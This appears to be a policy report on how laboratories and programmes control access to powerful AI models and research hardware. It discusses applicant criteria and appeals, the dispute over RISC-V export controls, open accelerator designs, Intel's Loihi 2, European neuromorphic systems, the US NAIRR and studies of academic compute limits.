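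An appeal is most valuable when someone other than the original decision-maker hears it. OpenAI directs people with questions about a GPT-Rosalind decision to the instructions in their decision notice or to its support staff. Under its *Researcher Access Program*, OpenAI tells safety researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. In both cases OpenAI reviews its own decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, should administer access to powerful models. That would make decisions more independent, but probably slower.

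Published criteria let people see whether they qualify and challenge decisions that break the rules. They also show dangerous applicants what to fake, so the laboratory should rely on evidence that is hard to fake even when applicants know about it. For example, staff could talk to one of the applicant's colleagues, using contact details the staff found themselves.

People disagree about how rigid the criteria should be. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules that leave little room for local judgement, because vague ones lead to inconsistent decisions. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought a person should weigh the information each applicant provides, since automated checks can fail to recognise legitimate users in unusual circumstances. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to combine rules with judgement for an AI platform it is building.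 Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, call for clear, objective criteria set in advance, but also report that participants at CEPI's meetings wanted decisions about who is legitimate to consider context.

A laboratory can largely meet both demands by requiring every applicant to prove the same things but accepting several kinds of proof. For example, all applicants might have to show relevant experience, but they could do so with publications or a reference from a public health agency.

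### Three applicants under two rules

Suppose a laboratory has a level 3 model that designs viruses for delivering gene therapy, and three harmless people want to use it. A plant ecologist at a large university applies and gives no reason. So does an independent programmer who has published on gene therapy and belongs to a patients' research group. The third applicant works for a four-person gene-therapy company in Nairobi that the laboratory's staff have never heard of.

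| Applicant | Academic affiliation rule | Risk-tiered rule, hosted use | Risk-tiered rule, download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant ecologist | Gets the model | Admitted | Refused unless they give a good reason |
| Independent programmer | Refused | Admitted on the strength of the patients' group | Admitted after checks of identity, publications and reason |
| Company scientist | Refused | Admitted after staff look at the company's website | Admitted after a video call and a check of the company's work |

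The affiliation rule gives the model to the only applicant with no apparent use for it. The risk-tiered rule gives all three hosted access but lets only the two who need the files download them. The second rule takes far more work. If each download check took two hours, checking 1,000 applicants would take one employee about a year.

If the model were at level 1, all three could download it without checks. At level 4, the company scientist could probably download it by showing documents for a funded project. The programmer would also need a specific project to download it, and perhaps a sponsor, but could use the hosted version with a good reason.

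Suppose the ecologist does mean harm and invents a collaboration on gene therapy. With a convincing story, the ecologist might get the files under either rule, and the laboratory could not then see how they were used. If the laboratory offered only hosted use, it could compare the ecologist's requests with the stated project and close the account if they did not match.

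## Applying the decision to AI hardware

A laboratory can keep more control over hardware than over a model that people download. Anyone who copies a published chip design still needs a factory to make the chip, and a laboratory can recall a chip it has lent or limit each user's hours on a machine it hosts.

Hardware is also scarce. A million people can download the same weights, but an hour of processor time used by one project is unavailable to others. A laboratory that shares hardware therefore has to turn people away even if all of them are harmless. It has to judge which projects would make the best use of a machine as well as who might misuse it.

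The risk of misuse depends largely on how much computing power a user gets. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of the best processors, so lending someone a board with eight research chips adds little risk. Months of remote access to a large machine could add much more. The US rule of November 2026 on remote computing covers this kind of access. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

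### What RISC-V publishes

RISC-V, the open instruction set, began as an academic tool. Krste Asanović and his students at the University of California, Berkeley, started work on it in 2010. "It was only for ourselves and our friends," Asanović told Feng in the March 2026 NPR report *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry*. Companies around the world now use it, partly because they would have to pay for a licence to use the instruction sets of Intel or the British company Arm.

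RISC-V International, the Swiss-based organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard, publishes the specifications under a Creative Commons licence (Gallo, 2025, *RISC-V Takes First Step Toward International Standardization*). Anyone may use the specifications to make chips, and may keep their own designs secret and sell them. Only the RISC-V trademark needs a separate licence, according to the organisation's FAQ.

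RISC-V International publishes a manual of processor instructions but does not supply chip designs. The manual defines, for example, the pattern of ones and zeros for adding two numbers, and where the processor should put the result. An engineer still has to design the circuits that do the addition, so two companies can follow the same manual and produce chips that run the same program at very different speeds.

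RISC-V matters less to AI chips than its fame suggests. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia's and AMD's specialised AI chips typically use instruction sets the companies developed themselves. RISC-V competes mainly in general-purpose processors, such as those in phones and laptops. However, designers can add their own instructions to it, and some use small RISC-V processors to control the parts of an AI chip that do the heavy calculation.

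### What a reader could build from an open accelerator design

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that does a particular kind of calculation quickly. Unlike RISC-V, open accelerator designs include the circuits.

Berkeley's Gemmini is a program that generates accelerators for neural networks. The user chooses the accelerator's size, memory and number format, and Gemmini produces a description of the circuits. The core of the accelerator is a grid of small units that multiply and add numbers and pass the results to neighbouring units. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Gemmini connects the grid to a RISC-V processor, so the result is close to a complete computer.

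A grid of 16 by 16 units can do 256 multiplications and 256 additions per clock cycle, or 512 billion operations a second at a billion cycles a second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, can do nearly 4,000 times as many operations of the same kind. A Gemmini user can choose a bigger grid, but it would be of little use without much faster memory to supply it with numbers.

Nvidia published another design, NVDLA, in 2017. It runs trained neural networks, such as those that recognise objects in camera images. Nvidia supplied the circuit descriptions, a simulator and software. Nvidia has changed the public version little since the first few years, so a company that adopted NVDLA now would have to maintain it largely by itself.

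A student can simulate either design on an ordinary computer for free. An engineer can get working hardware for a few hundred to several thousand dollars by loading a small version onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange. A company could build the design into a camera or a toy after adding the missing parts and paying for manufacture. None of them would have a chip that rivals Nvidia's best processors, which depend on fast memory, links between thousands of chips, the most advanced factories and years of work on software.

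Governments can still restrict hardware after someone has published its design. According to CSET, the United States has controlled exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. A Chinese company can download Gemmini, but these controls make it harder to manufacture a large, fast version. Someone who wants to use published model weights faces no comparable barrier except the cost of processors.

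### The dispute over controlling RISC-V

American politicians began calling for export controls on RISC-V in 2023. *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*, a Reuters article reprinted by The Standard, quotes Marco Rubio, then a senator, accusing China of using open chip architecture "to dodge our sanctions". Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, feared that export law was inadequate for open technology, in chips or in AI. Eighteen members of Congress later asked the Biden administration how it would prevent China from dominating RISC-V.

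Calista Redmond, RISC-V International's chief executive at the time, replied in a blog post that October. She argued that RISC-V International was an open standards body that no single company or country controlled, and that splitting the standard would produce incompatible products and close off markets. She also compared RISC-V to Ethernet, the standard that lets computers on a network communicate. According to the Reuters account on TechCentral, she added that the published standards contain no more information about making a chip than Arm and similar companies already provide. However, nobody needs those companies' permission to use RISC-V.

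That difference worries the other side. In a letter of 30 September 2025 to the head of BIS, the US export control agency, Warner (2025) pointed out that Chinese companies can sell RISC-V chips without a licence for an American or British instruction set, a licence that BIS could make them lose. This is one reason China's leaders have given priority to RISC-V.

Warner's main complaint was that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium, held nearly half the seats on the organisation's board. Huawei and Phytium are both on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. He asked BIS to consider its deemed-export powers where American companies contribute to projects that blacklisted Chinese companies help to govern. He also wanted official guidance for American companies on joining such organisations.

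Warner's request was narrower than the calls of 2023. He praised open science and distinguished it from membership organisations led by large companies (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Published material is generally exempt from export controls, so his proposal would presumably affect the technical work that members share before publication, not the manual itself. But it could reach well beyond chips, because the letter also names the foundation that oversees PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build neural networks.

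Redmond had written that contributions to RISC-V came evenly from North America, Europe and Asia. That doesn't settle Warner's complaint, because a company can influence decisions through a board seat without contributing much, and the membership may have changed in the two years between their statements. Warner showed that Chinese companies had many seats, but he gave no example of a technical decision they had influenced in China's favor.

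Controls on American participants would be legally possible. In a Reuters article carried by Dawn, Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer who had served in the Commerce Department, said that rules on open technical discussion are rare but can be written. It is more doubtful that the controls would slow China, because the other participants could carry on without the Americans. RISC-V International moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, and CSET concludes that BIS's only clear option is to restrict what Americans do there.

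The 2019 controls on Huawei are a precedent. CSET recalls that they drove American companies out of important telecommunications standards bodies until BIS made an exception for standards work, which it later widened. American companies would also lose the benefit of a shared standard. In *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, the hardware designer bunnie told President Biden that small American manufacturers get tools and designs from the RISC-V community and share their improvements with it.

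Jacob Feldgoise of CSET accepts part of the case for control. He told Feng that RISC-V helps Chinese companies innovate more quickly, though it does not give them a finished design. He would respond by encouraging more American work on RISC-V. Asanović called export control of a freely available standard illogical, since China could create its own. That seems plausible, because the Chinese chipmaker Loongson already sells processors with an instruction set it developed itself. A new standard would have less software at first, so a cut-off might delay China for a while, but the existing RISC-V manual is already public and could not be taken back.

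In 2026 RISC-V moved closer to becoming a formal international standard. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-1* (2026), a record from the Serbian standards institute, shows that a draft based on the first volume of the manual was registered on 29 May. That volume covers the commands available to ordinary programs. The German institute took comments until 23 October, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-1* (2026). Gallo, who now leads RISC-V International, expects formal status to help its members sell in countries that base their own standards on international ones. Formal status would also give more countries a reason to oppose American control.

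### Intel's Loihi 2

Intel restricts Loihi 2, the second version of its brain-inspired chip, much more tightly. An ordinary AI processor works through large tables of numbers at every step. Loihi's artificial neurons stay idle most of the time, and each sends a brief signal, called a spike, only when its combined inputs reach a threshold. This can save energy when little is changing, such as when a sensor monitors an empty room.

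Intel makes Loihi 2 available only to members of the Intel Neuromorphic Research Community and does not sell it as a product. Different people get access to different parts of the technology.

| What Intel provides | Who can get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| General Lava software, for writing programs with spiking neurons | Anyone | Open-source licences |
| Lava extension for Loihi | Approved projects | Signed agreement |
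| Remote use of Loihi systems | Approved projects | Signed agreement; Intel runs the machines |
| Loihi 2 system on loan | Academic members whose project needs it on site | Free for up to a year |
| Loihi 2 system to keep | Company and government members with longer-term needs | Purchase |

Intel's *Join the INRC* requires project leaders to be permanent employees of an established research organisation, such as a university, company or government laboratory. Access is therefore research-only rather than academic-only, although academics get better terms because they can borrow a system that others have to buy. Students can join a project but cannot lead one, and independent researchers have no obvious way to get access except by joining someone else's project.

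Most members use the chips remotely. Before Intel sends out hardware, it checks whether the group has explained why it needs a system on site, built a working model with spiking neurons, rewritten it in Lava, and tried it remotely or in simulation. Groups that have done all this get priority. These checks are sensible for a scarce research chip because they mostly establish whether a group is ready to use it. Intel learns little from them about whether the group is dangerous, so a laboratory worried about misuse would need to ask different questions.

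In return, members must report their results to Intel, which may use the reports to promote or improve its chips, though members keep ownership of the results. They must also show Intel their papers before submitting them, so that it can remove confidential information. Intel promises not to use this review to suppress unfavourable results, but scientists still have to trust its judgement of what is confidential. These terms are less demanding than DuPont's were for engineered mice, because Intel claims no share of revenue from later products.

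Someone Intel turns down can still write and test programs with Lava on an ordinary computer, but they can't measure the programs' speed or energy use on Loihi 2. Those measurements are the main reason to want the chip.

It is unclear how active the programme still is. Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* describes membership as free and open to all qualified groups, but the page is undated. Intel has closed its call for projects seeking funding. A group should ask what machines and support are available before it builds a grant proposal around Loihi 2. Borrowed or hosted hardware generally carries this risk because a company can end a research programme at any time, while people who have downloaded a design can keep using it.

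### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS in Europe

Researchers can use two comparable European systems through EBRAINS, a research network that grew out of the EU's Human Brain Project. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, links about a million small conventional processor cores to simulate spiking neurons. BrainScaleS-2, at Heidelberg University, has analogue circuits whose voltages behave like those of real neurons, but about a thousand times faster.

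Researchers can describe a network of neurons for either machine in PyNN, a free programming tool that also works with ordinary simulators, so they can run the same experiment on both machines and in a simulator to see whether the hardware affected the result. A newcomer can try a small experiment on BrainScaleS-2 from a web browser before asking for more time. Intel requires a project proposal and a signed agreement first, which is a bigger obstacle for someone who doesn't yet know whether its chip would help.

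Public funding makes these machines less dependent on one company's plans, but it runs out. The EU's current grant of about €38 million to EBRAINS began in January 2024 and was due to last three years. A group planning experiments for 2027 should check what will replace the grant.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The United States shares a much larger and more conventional collection of machines through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and with companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF is now making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*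 (2026).

In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to run it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators.

NSF intends the programme to be permanent, but its funding is for a limited term. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) offered up to $35 million over up to five years, or about $7 million a year. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and does not guarantee renewal. The money comes from the agency's normal budget, a spokesperson told FedScoop.

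The $35 million pays for coordination, a website, training and support. It does not buy processors or fund research. In January 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full national resource would need $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing and other resources. The two figures cover different things, so they are not directly comparable. NAIRR depends on machines that other programmes pay for and on gifts from companies. In January 2026 the contributions of Nvidia's cloud service, Amazon and Google were "on pause", according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

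Like Intel's programme, NAIRR is limited to research but is open to people outside academia. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits, government agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants among eligible applicants. Applicants need an institutional email address, which rules out most people who work alone. Users must work in the United States, but only a few of the machines require US citizenship. Users must also make their results openly available, so a company could not use NAIRR to develop a secret product.

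An applicant for research time writes up to three pages on the project's goal, the computing it needs and the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess each proposal for its fit with NAIRR's aims, feasibility, readiness and need. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and may offer less time than requested. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to expect a decision within three months and another one to three weeks to set up access. The project then has 12 months to use its allowance.

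Applicants have to calculate that allowance themselves. In one of Dahan and colleagues' examples, a teacher asks for 3,000 GPU-hours because 150 students each need a large GPU, the type of processor most AI researchers use, for ten hours a week over two weeks. A research group that has never used such a machine can't easily make this estimate, so NAIRR also offers start-up projects of up to three months on a single machine. Applicants for these fill in an online form, can add a page of explanation, and are reviewed within two weeks.

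NAIRR also gives researchers access to unusual AI chips that few universities could buy, including those from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. A chip company that wants academics to test its hardware can contribute it to a programme like this and leave the peer review to others. The company still has a say in which projects get its machines, because its representative sits on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the companies.

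### Whether a lack of computing power holds academics back

A CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023, found that computing power was not their main constraint, although programmes like NAIRR are based on the assumption that academics need more of it. More of the researchers named talent than computing power as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on what they could attempt. They also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing power.

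Academics in the survey spent less on computing than industry researchers but reported using similar amounts of hardware. They more often said that their needs were growing faster than their access. The heaviest users in both groups worried most about falling behind.

A later study seems to point the other way. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers about large, general-purpose AI models and surveyed 229 authors. It reported that leading conferences were more likely to accept papers from groups with more GPUs, and that papers that used more computing power tended to receive more citations.

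The evidence on acceptance is weak. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes the papers it turns down, so Hao and colleagues had just 613 rejected or withdrawn papers for comparison. These used fewer GPUs on average, but the overall pattern of use was "very similar" in the two groups. The GPU data were also poor. Only about one paper in six gave the number used, and when the researchers asked authors, nearly half reported using more than their paper indicated.

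The link between computing power and citations is somewhat stronger, but it doesn't prove that computing power caused the citations. Famous universities have more processors, but they also have well-known professors, more money and better-connected students. Hao and colleagues conclude that adding GPUs does not automatically give research more impact.

Their figures on ordinary projects fit CSET's survey quite well. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, which many universities can afford. The mean was 46, because a few papers used far more. Papers on training new models from scratch used significantly more GPUs than papers on adapting or running existing ones.

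Academics now do little of the most expensive AI work. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 notable models. Among those that used the most computing for their time, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industrial laboratories alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

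The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. CSET asked researchers what limited their projects, but researchers usually choose projects that suit the machines they have, so they are less likely to name hardware as a limit. Hao and colleagues looked mostly at finished and published projects. Neither study could count the large models that academics never considered training. Besiroglu and colleagues' figures come closer to showing that loss, though academics may also have left this work to industry because they found other questions more interesting.

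Computing power therefore seems to restrict which questions academics can study more than how many papers they write. Open weights make up for part of the shortage, because they let universities study models they could not have trained. Google published BERT, a language model, in 2018, and between 2019 and 2021 the number of papers at one leading conference that used or studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled. But published weights don't let anyone test how a different training method would have changed the model, unless they can train it again.

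A programme that shares machines has to choose between these uses. Dahan and colleagues' list includes 1,360 H100-class GPUs in five federally funded systems, some of which also serve other programmes. These GPUs could support 340 projects at once if each project used four full-time. A single attempt to train a large model could take all 608 GPUs in the biggest system and displace 152 of those projects. CSET warns that providing large-scale computing could worsen existing inequalities, since the groups best prepared to use it tend to have plenty already. Small allowances would help more people but leave the training of large models to industry.
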